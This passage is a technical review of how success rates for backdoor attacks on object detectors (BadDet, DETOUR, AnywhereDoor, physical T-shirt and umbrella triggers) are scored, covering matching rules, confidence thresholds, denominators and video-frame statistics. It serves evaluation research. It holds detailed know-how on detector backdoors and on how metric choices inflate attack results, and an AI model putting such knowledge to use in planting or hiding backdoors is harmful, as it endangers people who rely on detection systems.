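Reimplementation can also change a rule unintentionally. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, the documentation of a software toolkit that includes the four BadDet attacks, defines disappearance as a true box with no overlapping prediction that meets the IoU threshold, without mentioning the prediction's class. Chan and colleagues count boxes "of the target class" that vanish, which is most naturally read as a class-aware rule. The same detector could therefore get a lower disappearance score under the toolkit's definition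 than under the original one.

| Disappearance rule | A box that prevents success | Reference box | Relabelled car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | same class | true box | disappeared |
| Dunnett and colleagues | same class | true box | disappeared |
| Lu and colleagues, targeted removal | same class | clean prediction | disappeared |
| Liu and colleagues | any class | true box | still detected |
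| Yin and colleagues | any class | true box | still detected |
| Armory | any class, as worded | true box | still detected |

The table treats car B as an eligible object in every row, although Chan and colleagues would attack only objects of the target class.

The better rule depends on what the detector is for. A car that brakes for both pedestrians and cyclists still brakes for a pedestrian relabelled as a cyclist. But a camera that counts people entering a building will undercount them whether the detector relabels a person or misses them.

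Class-agnostic matching can also hide a disappearance when objects overlap. Suppose a motorcyclist is riding towards the camera, and the rider's true box is 60 pixels wide and 120 high while the motorbike's is 60 wide and 100 high. Their overlap is 60 wide and 90 high, or 5,400 pixels, and their combined area is 7,200 + 6,000 − 5,400 = 7,800, so the IoU is 0.69. If the attack removes the rider's predicted box but leaves the motorbike's, a class-agnostic rule with a cut-off of 0.5 still counts the rider as detected.

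The same picture can produce a false success in a misclassification test. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to call the motorbike a "person", and the trigger has no effect. The rider's correct "person" box has an IoU of 0.69 with the motorbike's box. Lu and colleagues' algorithm for targeted misclassification looks for a "person" box at the motorbike's position, finds the rider's, and records a success. Both classes are in the five-class subset they use for this attack.

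To prevent this, an evaluator can require that the target-class box was absent from the clean image. Chan and colleagues imply this check by counting only boxes whose class changes "due to the presence of the trigger". Liu and colleagues exclude true objects that already belong to the target class. Without that exclusion, a correct "person" detection on person A would satisfy their formula for targeted misclassification.

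### When a missing box counts as a wrong label

In an untargeted misclassification attack, any wrong class will do. Lu and colleagues describe the goal clearly: the detector should still find every object and draw its box correctly, but give it a wrong class. The project page from HKU-TASR, the account that hosts the AnywhereDoor code, also describes objects that are detected but mislabelled. The printed scoring algorithm appears to be looser. For each box that the detector predicted on the clean image, it does the following:

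1. Assume that the misclassification has succeeded.
2. Look in the triggered image for a box of the same class with an IoU above 0.5. If there is one, change the result to a failure.
3. If that box really comes from another object that the attack has misclassified, change the result back to a success.

The last step handles overlapping objects. The attack trains the detector to give each object the next class in the dataset's list, so in VOC a bus becomes a "car" and a car becomes a "cat". If a bus and a car overlap, the "car" box predicted for the bus may also cover part of the car. That box shouldn't count as evidence that the detector still recognises the car.

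The algorithm never requires a box of a different class. If the detector outputs no box for the object, the search finds nothing and the initial assumption stands, so the algorithm records a misclassification. Apart from the exception for overlapping objects, this is the authors' test for targeted removal. A detector that returned an empty list for every triggered image would score 100% on both misclassification and targeted removal.

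The paper's text gives a different rule, under which a misclassification succeeds when a box in the triggered image has a different class from the corresponding box in the clean image. An object that has vanished should count as a failure because it has no corresponding box in the triggered image. The printed algorithm may be a simplified version of code that includes this condition, or the text may describe what was intended while the algorithm describes what was calculated.

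One result fits the looser reading. Lu and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from a Faster R-CNN detector by pruning, which disables part of the network. This badly damaged the detector, and its clean mAP fell from 53.1 to 18.3. The attack scores changed very unevenly:

| Attack goal | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted removal | 97.5% | 61.1% |
| Targeted removal | 86.2% | 61.8% |
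| Untargeted misclassification | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Targeted misclassification | 80.6% | 9.1% |
| Untargeted generation | 88.8% | 13.1% |

Targeted misclassification and generation both require the detector to output something new, and both scores fell sharply. Removal only requires a box to disappear, and its scores stayed above 60%. Untargeted misclassification behaved more like removal, with a score of 90.0%. One would expect this if the damaged detector often missed triggered objects and the algorithm counted them as misclassified.

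The pattern doesn't prove it, because untargeted misclassification is easier anyway. VOC has 20 classes, so any of 19 wrong labels counts as a success, while targeted misclassification requires one particular label. A damaged detector that kept every box and assigned wrong labels at random would score 100% on the untargeted test and about 5% on the targeted one, which is also not far from 90.0% and 9.1%.

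An evaluator could separate the two explanations by counting the recorded successes in which the triggered image has an overlapping box of another class. The detector relabelled the object in those cases and missed it in the rest. HKU-TASR provides the source code, pre-trained detectors and an evaluation script, so other researchers can compare the scoring code with the printed algorithm and make this count on the original models. Until someone makes the count, the 97.8% for the unpruned detector is safest to read as the share of objects that lost their original label, including an unknown number that also lost their box.

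### Boxes for objects that do not exist

For generation attacks, Chan and colleagues match predictions against the intended box of 30 by 60 pixels around the trigger. A match requires an IoU above 0.5, which is demanding for such a small box. If a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels to one side, the two boxes share 20 × 60 = 1,200 of the 2,400 pixels they cover together. The IoU is then exactly 0.5, so the attack counts as a failure.

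The predicted box must also be about the right size. If the detector reports a phantom person twice as wide and twice as high as intended, centred on the trigger, the IoU is 1,800 ÷ 7,200, or 0.25. The attack counts as a failure, although a larger phantom could be just as dangerous on a motorway. The success rates of 95.4% to 98.3% that Chan and colleagues report for generation are more impressive because the detectors had to learn the size and position of the box as well as its label.

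Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector predicts a box whose IoU with every real object is below the cut-off. The box must have the target class in a targeted attack, but can have any class in an untargeted one. It can be any size and can appear far from the trigger. Raising the cut-off makes success easier under this rule, because more boxes fall below it, but harder under the BadDet rule. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a badly placed detection of a real object can also count as an invented object. For example, if the only box on a real person has an IoU of 0.43 with the true box and the cut-off is 0.5, that box counts as a new "person".

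Lu and colleagues don't use IoU to measure generation. They count an attack on an image as successful if the detector reports more boxes with the trigger than without it. This suits their version of the goal, because they train the detector to add slightly moved and resized copies of the boxes on real objects. Many of these copies would overlap the originals too much to count under a rule that requires new boxes to be in empty space. But a single extra box is enough for success, so a box whose score rises from 0.29 to 0.31 can turn a failure into a success. The count can also miss an invented object if the trigger makes a real one vanish at the same time.

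The table shows the results of applying the three rules to some possible outputs. In each case, the target class is "person", the trigger lies on an empty stretch of road, and every box clears the confidence threshold. Rules that need an IoU cut-off use 0.5.

| Change after adding the trigger | Chan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, targeted | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "person" box of 30 by 60 pixels appears, centred on the trigger | success | success | success |
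| A "person" box of 60 by 120 pixels appears, centred on the trigger | failure | success | success |
| A second "car" box appears on a real car, with an IoU of 0.80 | failure | failure | success |
| The intended "person" box appears and a real car's box vanishes | success | success | failure |
| The box on a real person shifts until its IoU is 0.43 | failure | success | failure |

Ordinary false positives can also satisfy the looser rules. When Liu and colleagues moved the trigger across the image, their BadNets baseline, trained with the trigger in a corner, averaged 4.45% attack success for global misclassification, 27.40% for targeted generation and 58.25% for untargeted generation. The backdoor may respond to a wider range of trigger positions when the attack only requires a false object. But under the untargeted rule, a stray box of any class anywhere in the image counts as a success,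 so some of the 58.25% may be unrelated to the trigger. Running the same test on images without the trigger would show how often such boxes appear anyway.

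## Setting the confidence threshold

If a trigger lowers the score of a person's box from 0.51 to 0.49, the box disappears at a confidence threshold of 0.5, even though its score barely changed and it may not have moved. A user with a threshold of 0.45 would still see the box.

The table shows the invented scene rescored at four confidence thresholds, with an IoU cut-off of 0.5. Car B counts as disappeared when no "car" box remains.

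| Confidence threshold | Person A disappears | Car B disappears | Car B becomes a "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | failure | failure | success |
| 0.5 | success | failure | success |
| 0.6 | success | success | success |
| 0.75 | success | success | failure |

Person A's result changes at a threshold of 0.48, the score of A's box. Car B's results change at 0.55 and 0.70, the scores of its "car" and "person" boxes. Every attack looks successful at 0.6, so an evaluator who wanted that result could choose that threshold.

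### How the threshold affects each goal

A high confidence threshold makes disappearance attacks look more successful, because it removes low-confidence boxes that the detector still places on the object. A low threshold does the same for misclassification attacks, which need a box with the attacker's label, and for generation attacks, which need a box where there is no object. It also makes an object's true label more likely to remain alongside the attacker's.

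These directions are certain only if the set of attacked objects stays fixed and success depends on the triggered image alone. Lu and colleagues filter the clean predictions at the same threshold as the triggered ones, so the threshold also determines which objects are in the test. Suppose a detector finds 100 objects on clean images at a threshold of 0.3, and 80 of them score above 0.5. The trigger lowers the scores of the other 20 and 40 of the 80 to below 0.3, and lowers 4 more of the 80 to between 0.3 and 0.5. The removal rate is then 60% (60 of 100) at a threshold of 0.3 but 55% (44 of 80) at 0.5, so the higher threshold makes this attack look weaker.

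Raising the threshold can also either increase or decrease the measured success under their generation rule, which counts boxes. If the trigger raises the score of an existing box from 0.4 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the count goes up at a threshold of 0.5 but stays the same at 0.3. Under their algorithm as printed, the threshold affects untargeted misclassification in the same way as removal.

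### Thresholds in published evaluations

Chan and colleagues use a confidence threshold of 0.5 for all four of their attack goals. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) uses the same value for disappearance, misclassification and generation attacks triggered by a faint change to the pixels in one region of the image. Lu and colleagues use 0.3.

Shin's attacks rank in the order that a high threshold would favour. On Faster R-CNN, disappearance succeeds 98.3% of the time, misclassification 95.02% and generation 87.11%, and disappearance also ranks first on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. But the threshold can't fully explain this order, because Chan and colleagues get the opposite order with a threshold of 0.5. Their generation attack succeeds at least 95.4% of the time, and their disappearance attack at most 80.0%.

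Neither DETOUR nor BadDet+ states a confidence threshold for its success rates. Liu and colleagues define a score for every box but leave it out of the success formulas for all six DETOUR goals. The only filter they mention there is non-maximum suppression, which keeps isolated low-scoring boxes. They must have used some other filter, because their DETR detector outputs a fixed number of predictions for every image. If all of those counted, nearly every image would contain a stray box and untargeted generation would succeed almost everywhere, but their BadNets baseline averages only 58.25%. They may have dropped the predictions that DETR assigns to its "no object" class, which would work as a kind of threshold, but the formulas don't include this step.

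Dunnett and colleagues must have used a threshold too, since their disappearance rates for BadDet+ on COCO are 97% to 98%, and few objects would disappear if even the lowest-confidence boxes counted as detections. They took their detectors from several code bases, so the threshold may differ between detectors if they kept the default settings. A low threshold might also partly explain why BadDet's misclassification rate jumped when they retrained it on COCO.

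The code could settle both cases. Dunnett and colleagues promise to release theirs once their paper is accepted, and Liu and colleagues say they plan to release theirs. The symbol τ also has different meanings across the papers. Lu and colleagues use it for the confidence threshold, while Liu and colleagues use it for the IoU cut-off. Dunnett and colleagues use it for a boundary in the BadDet+ training penalty, and then for the IoU cut-off in an appendix.

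### Whether the successes are marginal

If most of the vanished boxes scored 0.49, a disappearance rate would mean little. Chan and colleagues rule this out for BadDet by reporting the scores of the boxes behind their success rates:

| Goal | Mean score of the successful cases | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | below 0.22 | over 80% score below 0.15 |
| Generation | above 0.95 | over 95% score above 0.98 |
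| Regional misclassification | above 0.86 | over 80% score above 0.93 |
| Global misclassification | above 0.80 | over 80% score above 0.85 |

Without the trigger, boxes of the target class average more than 0.75, so a typical vanished box has lost most of its score.

These figures give lower bounds on the success rates at other thresholds. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, disappearance succeeds for 80.0% of objects at a threshold of 0.5. Since over 80% of the boxes for those objects score below 0.15, the rate would still be above 64% at a threshold of 0.15. The 95.4% success rate for generation on that detector would likewise stay above 90% at a threshold of 0.98.

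However, the figures cover only successful attacks. A vanished box scores below 0.5 by definition, and a relabelled one scores above it. We don't know how many triggered people kept a box at 0.55 and would have "disappeared" at a threshold of 0.6, or how many cars got a "person" box at 0.4 and would have counted as misclassified at a threshold of 0.3. Cases like the second did occur, though not necessarily with cars. When Chan and colleagues tested a method for spotting triggered images, they noticed that the detector sometimes gives the target class a low score.

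The threshold matters most when someone claims to have removed a backdoor. Chan and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN detector backdoored on COCO, trained it further on clean VOC2007 images, and found that regional misclassification then succeeded only 18.1% of the time. If the extra training had only lowered many "person" scores from 0.9 to 0.4, the backdoor would look erased at a threshold of 0.5, but the attack would still work on a detector run at 0.3.

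### Why 0.5 means different things for different detectors

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the boxes it scores at 0.7 are correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors based on neural networks are inherently miscalibrated, whether or not the images resemble their training data.

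Suppose one detector scores a clearly visible car at 0.9 and another scores it at 0.6. A trigger that reduces each score by 30% lowers them to 0.63 and 0.42. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack fails on the first detector and succeeds on the second, although the trigger had the same proportional effect on both.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and found that the usable thresholds vary greatly even between training runs of the same design. A clean detector and a backdoored detector also come from different training runs, so giving both a threshold of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

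Scores can vary within a single detector too. Some newer detectors look for whatever the user describes in a text prompt, and *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) notes that the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) deals with distance. It proves that the threshold with the lowest expected cost is the lowest score at which

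P(correct) ÷ P(false) ≥ cost of a false detection ÷ cost of a missed object

If a miss is four times as bad as a false detection, the user should accept any box with at least a 20% chance of being correct. When distant objects get lower scores than equally reliable detections nearby, a 20% chance corresponds to a lower score for them, so a single threshold is too strict at long range. Distant objects are then easier to attack, because their boxes already score close to the threshold.

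Miscalibration may have affected a published comparison. Lu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for all three of their detectors and concluded that YOLOv3 is comparatively resilient. These are their success rates on VOC:

| Goal | Faster R-CNN | DETR | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted removal | 97.5% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Targeted removal | 86.2% | 91.1% | 97.5% |
| Untargeted misclassification | 97.8% | 99.6% | 95.6% |
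| Targeted misclassification | 80.6% | 83.0% | 52.2% |
| Untargeted generation | 88.8% | 98.3% | 50.7% |

YOLOv3 is the easiest of the three to attack when the goal is to remove boxes, and the hardest when the goal is to change a label or add a box. We would expect this if YOLOv3 gave lower scores, because 0.3 would then be a stricter threshold for it than for the others. The pattern is weaker on COCO, where YOLOv3 is again the hardest to attack with targeted misclassification and generation but falls between the other two on removal. Alternatively, it may be harder to make YOLOv3 detect objects that aren't there. Repeating the test at a lower threshold would help to separate the two explanations.

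One response is to correct the scores after training. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) describes work by Kuzucu and colleagues on isotonic regression, which remaps a detector's scores to fit its observed accuracy without reversing their order. On COCO, this did more than 7 points better on a standard measure of calibration error than a detector designed to be well calibrated. But better calibration doesn't guarantee a particular miss rate, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) points out. Two perfectly calibrated detectors can both be right about half of the boxes they score at 0.5, while one of them finds far fewer objects.

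### Plotting success against the threshold

An evaluator can plot the success rate at many thresholds, for example from 0.05 to 0.95, instead of relying on one. This takes little extra computing because the detector runs only once on each image. The evaluator saves all the boxes, even the low-scoring ones, and a script repeats the filtering and matching at each threshold. If the curve is flat, the choice of threshold hardly matters, while a steep curve around 0.5 shows that many boxes have scores close to the usual threshold.

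A disappearance curve needs to be compared with the same curve for clean images. Every disappearance curve rises towards 100% as the threshold approaches 1, because the detector then reports almost nothing, with or without a trigger. If 90% of triggered objects are missing at a threshold of 0.9, but 70% of the same objects are missing without the trigger, the detector would have missed most of that 90% anyway.

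Curves for two detectors are also hard to compare, since a confidence score of 0.4 can mean different things on each. Researchers in pedestrian detection avoid this problem by comparing detectors at equal numbers of false positives per image. Feifel and colleagues, for example, use nine values from 0.01 to 1 and look up the threshold at which each detector reaches each value. A backdoor evaluator could do the same with clean images and plot attack success against the number of false positives per image.

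The main drawback of a curve is that it doesn't give a single number. It takes up space and doesn't fit in a results table, and someone who wants to quote one figure can pick the most flattering point.

### Fixing the threshold on clean images

The alternative is to choose one threshold by a stated rule, using clean images only, before scoring the attack. The rule might require a certain precision, or it might maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

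F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

AP is no use for this purpose, because it takes in boxes at every score.

The two rules can lead to very different thresholds. In the average precision example, the five "car" predictions have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. F1 is 0.40 with only the top prediction, 0.75 with the top four and 0.67 with all five, so it is highest at any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.60. Requiring 90% precision would leave only the top prediction, so the threshold would have to be above 0.90, and the detector would find one car in four.

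The example also shows that a range of thresholds may tie for the best F1. Person A's score of 0.48 falls inside that range, so A could count as detected or vanished depending on which threshold the evaluator picks. The evaluator needs a tie-break, such as the middle of the range, and has to choose it before seeing the attack results.

*From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) sets the threshold for ordinary detectors by trying values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 on one dataset, then uses the value with the best F1-type score for tests on another. The chosen thresholds are 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World. Testing a disappearance attack on either detector at the customary 0.5 would probably overstate the attack's success, because many useful detections would be missing even without the attack.

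A threshold chosen on one set of images may not suit another. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) uses a YOLOv8 detector to find crystal defects in microscope images. The detector's F1 curve on the validation images was flat over a wide range and collapsed above 0.7, but a threshold of 0.025 was chosen after a trial on part of a real test image. At that threshold, it counted defects in the full image with 98.6% accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem with driving images. A Faster R-CNN variant had its thresholds tuned on one dataset, and most of its errors on another were missed objects.

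For backdoor tests, such misses would inflate the disappearance rate. An evaluator who tests with photographed triggers should therefore set the threshold on photographs of similar scenes without the trigger, not on the training dataset. The evaluator has to collect and label these extra images and keep them separate from the ones used to score the attack. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) sets the threshold to give a statistical guarantee on an error the user chooses, such as the share of objects missed.

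## Choosing the unit and the denominator

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the trigger makes person A disappear from the invented scene and leaves car B detected. The detector misses dog C both with and without the trigger, so the attack success rate depends on how the evaluator scores C. The rate is 67% (two of three objects) if the evaluator counts C as a disappearance, 50% (one of two) if they exclude it, and 33% (one of three) if they count it as a failed attack.

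Misclassification has the same problem. With "person" as the target class, only B and C are eligible. B gains a "person" box and C gets no box, so the rate is 50% over the labelled objects but 100% over the objects the detector had found.

### Objects the detector had already missed

Let r be the clean recall, meaning the share of attacked objects that the detector finds without the trigger, and let s be the share of those found objects that the trigger suppresses. Out of N labelled objects, the detector has already missed (1 − r)N, and the trigger removes another r × s × N. If every object missing from the triggered output counts as a success, then

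Disappearance rate = (1 − r) + r × s = 1 − r(1 − s)

The rate is s if the evaluator tests only the objects that the detector found, and r × s if the objects it missed earlier stay in the denominator as failures. All three formulas assume that the trigger never helps the detector find an object it had missed.

| Clean recall r | Suppressed share s | Earlier misses count as successes | Earlier misses left out | Earlier misses count as failures |
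|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 94% | 90% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 91% | 90% | 81% |

If objects that the detector misses without the trigger count as attack successes, a trigger that does nothing scores 40% on a detector with a recall of 0.6. Counting these misses also makes weak detectors look easier to attack. A trigger that suppresses half of the objects a detector finds without it scores 70% when recall is 0.6 and 55% when recall is 0.9.

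Counting earlier misses as successes adds (1 − r)(1 − s) to the rate, which is a lot for a weak attack and almost nothing for a strong one. A reader who knows the recall can undo it:

s = 1 − (1 − published rate) ÷ r

At a recall of 0.6, a published rate of 98% means that the trigger suppressed about 97% of the objects the detector found without it, so the two rates are nearly the same. A published rate of 50% means that the trigger suppressed only about 17% of those objects.

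In misclassification tests, objects the detector misses lower the attack success rate when the denominator is all labelled objects. If recall is r and the trigger relabels a share m of the detected objects and none of the others, the rate is r × m. At a recall of 0.6, an attack that relabels 95% of detected objects has a success rate of 57%.

Chan and colleagues attribute their lower misclassification rate on COCO (62.8%, against 88.2% on VOC2007) to missed small objects. If the trigger relabelled the same share of detected objects on both datasets, recall on COCO would have to be about 71% of recall on VOC2007. That is plausible, since the detector's clean mAP falls even further, from 67.2% on VOC2007 to 36.1% on COCO, although mAP also reflects wrong labels and false positives.

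However, the misclassification rate can exceed recall, because a trigger could make the detector report a "person" where it had detected nothing. Dog C could then count as a success, but an evaluator who tests only the objects detected without the trigger would exclude it.

### What each paper divides by

The table lists the denominators and what each would do with dog C, supposing that the attack applied to dogs.

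| Test | Denominator | Dog C |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, misclassification | labelled objects outside the target class | failure |
| Chan and colleagues, disappearance | labelled objects of the target class | not a success |
| Cheng and colleagues, disappearance | objects found on the clean image | left out |
| Yin and colleagues, both goals | cars found on the clean image | left out |
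| Lu and colleagues, removal and misclassification | boxes predicted on the clean image | left out |
| Liu and colleagues, all goals | images | no separate result |

For generation attacks, Chan and colleagues divide by the number of triggers and Lu and colleagues by the number of images. Neither measure uses recall, because there is no real object to miss.

In BadDet, Chan and colleagues score disappearance by dividing the number of boxes that vanish by the number of target-class boxes "in" the clean test set, which most naturally means the annotated ones. An object that the detector had already missed has no box to lose, so it shouldn't count as a success. Their results support this reading, since clean detectors score under 5% on the same test, and counting ordinary misses would almost certainly push them above that.

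If the denominator is every labelled object, the score is r × s and can't exceed the recall, r. The 80.0% reported for Faster R-CNN on COCO would then require the detector to find at least 80% of the people in clean images, with confidence scores above 0.5. Its AP for people is 56.8%. AP is roughly at least as large as recall times precision at any point on the curve, so precision at 80% recall could be no higher than about 71% (0.568 ÷ 0.8). A detector can have precision that low, but the denominator may instead be the boxes the detector found, in which case 80.0% is s itself.

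Chan and colleagues also found that, with Faster R-CNN, disappearance works better on COCO (80.0%) than on VOC (67.3%), the reverse of what happens with misclassification. The clean detectors' low scores rule out ordinary misses as the explanation. COCO may offer more people to learn from. When Chan and colleagues changed the target class from "person" to the much rarer "sheep", disappearance dropped to 37.2%, and they attribute this to the shortage of target objects.

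Yin and colleagues add a trigger to every car, whatever its size, but count a car only if the backdoored detector finds it in the clean image and assigns it the right class. This keeps the detector's ordinary failures out of the score. But if the attack has made the detector worse at finding cars in general, the cars it now misses in clean images are excluded too. The attack success rate then looks the same as before, and the damage shows up only in the clean mAP.

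Lu and colleagues' denominator has a different weakness. It counts all boxes in the clean prediction, including false positives. Suppose the detector outputs 100 boxes above their threshold of 0.3, of which 80 are on real objects and 20 are false positives. If the trigger removes 30 of the real detections and 15 of the false ones, the removal rate is 45%, but only 37.5% of the detected real objects have vanished. False positives tend to have low scores, so almost any disturbance may remove them.

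The denominator also changes when the detector changes. The untargeted removal rate of 61.1% after pruning covers only the boxes that the damaged detector still produced on clean images, and these were probably on fewer and easier objects.

Dunnett and colleagues score disappearance separately for each triggered object, using a metric they call instance-level ASR. They introduced it because earlier work relied on mAP to judge disappearance.

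Ordinary misses affect low scores on this measure much more than high ones. On COCO, the UBA attack scores 28.65% with FCOS. If that score counts objects the detector missed without the trigger as successes, and the detector's recall on these objects is 0.75, then the trigger suppressed only 4.9% of the objects the detector would otherwise have found. Under the same assumptions, the score for BadDet+ on Faster R-CNN would fall only from 98.46% to 97.9%. Strong attacks would still rank above weak ones, but a weak attack's score could greatly overstate its effect.

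### One image, several objects

The evaluator can also score whole images, and then has to decide how many objects must succumb before the image counts. Suppose that each of k objects in an image succumbs with probability p, independently of the others. Then

Chance that at least one succumbs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chance that all succumb = pᵏ

With seven objects per image, the two rules give very different scores:

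| Success per object | At least one of 7 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.2% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 47.8% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 93.2% |

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each object independently, it will affect at least one object in about 99% of images that contain seven objects, but every object in fewer than 1% of them. The attack therefore looks almost perfect if one affected object counts as success, and useless if all seven must be affected. Seven is a realistic number for COCO, which has about 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images, or 7.6 per image.

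Images vary widely around this average, though, and the two rules agree when an image has only one object. Attacks on objects in the same image also tend to succeed or fail together, especially if a single trigger has to affect all of them. Both effects bring the scores closer together. In each row below, the attack succeeds on 50% of objects overall.

| Test images | At least one | All |
|---|---|---|
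| 7 objects in every image, independent | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 object in half of the images and 13 in the rest, independent | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 7 objects, with 90% success in half of the images and 10% in the rest | 76.1% | 23.9% |
| 7 objects that always succeed or fail together | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Knowing the number of objects is not enough to convert a per-image score into a per-object score. If every image has the same number of objects, the per-object rate lies between the "all" score and the "at least one" score. If the numbers differ, the rate can fall outside this range. Suppose the attack succeeds on all ten objects in one image and fails on the only object in another. It then succeeds on 91% of objects but only 50% of images under either rule.

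The suitable rule for counting an attack as successful depends on the harm. One phantom pedestrian is enough to make a car brake, so "at least one" suits that attack. A group of burglars gets past a camera only if the detector misses all of them, so "every one" suits that attack.

### Two scales in DETOUR

Liu and colleagues define success per image in an appendix. A misclassification attack succeeds if at least one predicted box on a real object has the wrong class, or the attacker's class in the targeted version. A generation attack also needs only one box. A disappearance attack succeeds only if the detector misses every object in the image, or every object of the target class.

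With the trigger in the corner, DETOUR gets 84.72% for global misclassification and 97.69% for untargeted disappearance. The results table puts these scores in one column, so a reader would conclude that disappearance works somewhat better.

If every image had seven eligible objects, the gap could be far larger. The 84.72% would then correspond to a per-object rate anywhere from 12.1%, if each successful image had one relabelled object, to 84.72%, if all seven were relabelled. The 97.69% would correspond to a per-object rate between 97.69% and 99.67%, because the failed images might have lost up to six of their seven objects. The average of 94.16% over all six goals combines four goals that need only one success per image with two that need success on every eligible object.

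The main text and another appendix instead describe the success rate as a percentage of objects. Liu and colleagues also can't have applied the printed formula for targeted disappearance to the full set of test images. They must have left out the images without people or counted in some other way. An image without people meets the formula's condition automatically, because there is no person to detect. Far more than a tenth of COCO images show no people, so every attack on the "person" class should score well above 10%, but the Blended baseline, which mixes a faint trigger into the image, scores 9.50%.

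The difference matters for comparisons with BadDet. Chan and colleagues count objects and report 47.4% for global misclassification on COCO with Faster R-CNN. Under an "at least one" rule with seven independent objects per image, that attack would score 98.9%, higher than DETOUR's score. If the objects in an image always changed together, the score would stay at 47.4%. The detectors differ too, so the two published figures don't show which attack is stronger.

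### Pooling objects or averaging classes

An evaluator who counts objects can pool them all or average the rates for each class. Pooling gives common classes most of the weight. VOC has 21 times as many people as buses, according to Lu and colleagues. Suppose a test set has 2,100 people and 100 buses, and the attack removes 50% of the people and 95% of the buses. The pooled rate is (1,050 + 95) ÷ 2,200, or 52%, while the average of the two class rates is 72.5%.

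Lu and colleagues use both methods. For untargeted removal, they add up the successes over all images and divide by the total number of boxes, so the result depends mostly on boxes containing people. For targeted removal, they run the attack separately for each class and average the results. On COCO with Faster R-CNN, the success rate is 97.1% for untargeted removal and 54.1% for targeted removal.

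The change of method probably doesn't explain that gap. They found that frequent classes were the hardest to attack, so they designed a way of choosing training images that puts more of the training on those classes. If those classes are still the hardest to attack in the finished detector, averaging over classes makes the targeted attack look better than pooling would, and the real gap is wider than 43 points.

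For targeted misclassification, the average runs over pairs of classes. VOC has hundreds of possible pairs, but the experiments use only five classes for this attack, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. Turning a bus into a person therefore counts as much as turning a person into a bus, although the two classes have different numbers of objects.

Class averages are also noisier than pooled scores. If a class has only 20 objects in the test set, one object changes that class's rate by 5 points and an average over 20 classes by 0.25 points. The same object would change a pooled score over 5,000 objects by 0.02 points.

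Pooling results across classes can hide classes on which an attack still works. When Chan and colleagues trained their backdoored COCO detectors further on clean VOC images, the pooled misclassification rates dropped to between 13.9% and 18.1%, but 38% of cars were still labelled "person", compared with 5% of televisions. They suggest that the further training changed what the detector had learned about "tv" because the label covers different things in the two datasets, including computer monitors in VOC. For road traffic, the rate for cars is more relevant than the pooled rate.

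### Counting video frames

Physical tests often use video, where the usual unit is the frame. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, train detectors to miss a person wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. Their success rate is the share of tested frames in which the detector misses that person. They filmed 19 clips at 60 frames per second, about 11,800 frames in total. Because only one person wears the shirt, the "at least one" and "all" criteria give the same result, even in clips with more than ten other people.

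In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) use an arrangement of objects as the trigger. They train a detector to mislabel or miss a person who is holding an umbrella overhead. They filmed nine videos at 60 frames per second, with 17,100 frames in total. The denominator of the success rate includes only frames in which the positions of the person's and umbrella's boxes meet the trigger condition. They use the other frames to compute a separate false trigger rate.

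The denominator needs as much care with video clips as with still images. In one of the T-shirt clips, the people walk away from the camera, and the detector misses the wearer in 5 of 661 frames. Ma and colleagues mark that clip "N/A" and leave it out of the averages because the bear logo, which is the trigger, isn't visible. In another clip, the wearer turns full circle. Ma and colleagues say that detectors find the wearer when the logo is out of view, yet they report a 100% attack success rate for CenterNet on that clip. Presumably they left out the frames that show the wearer's back, or CenterNet's results differed from the other detectors'.

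Leaving those frames out is right for measuring the effect of a visible trigger, but it overstates how long a person wearing the T-shirt would stay hidden from a real camera.

### Why thousands of frames are not thousands of trials

At 60 frames per second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 2 centimetres between consecutive frames, so the second adds very little evidence.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If n frames come from clips of m frames each, and any two frames in a clip have a correlation of ρ, then

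Effective number of frames = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Seventeen clips of 670 frames each contain 11,390 frames. These are equivalent to 168 independent frames if results within a clip have a correlation of 0.1, and to 34 if the correlation is 0.5. If every frame in a clip had the same result, they would be equivalent to 17, one per clip.

Ma and colleagues publish results for each clip, which can be used to estimate the margin of error. In one version, where the attacker controls the training of a Faster R-CNN detector, the attack averages 94.00% over 16 clips, with scores from 83.11% to 100%. The clips contain about 10,700 frames. Treating each frame as an independent trial gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points. Using the spread between clips gives about 3.2 points, the same as for roughly 210 independent frames.

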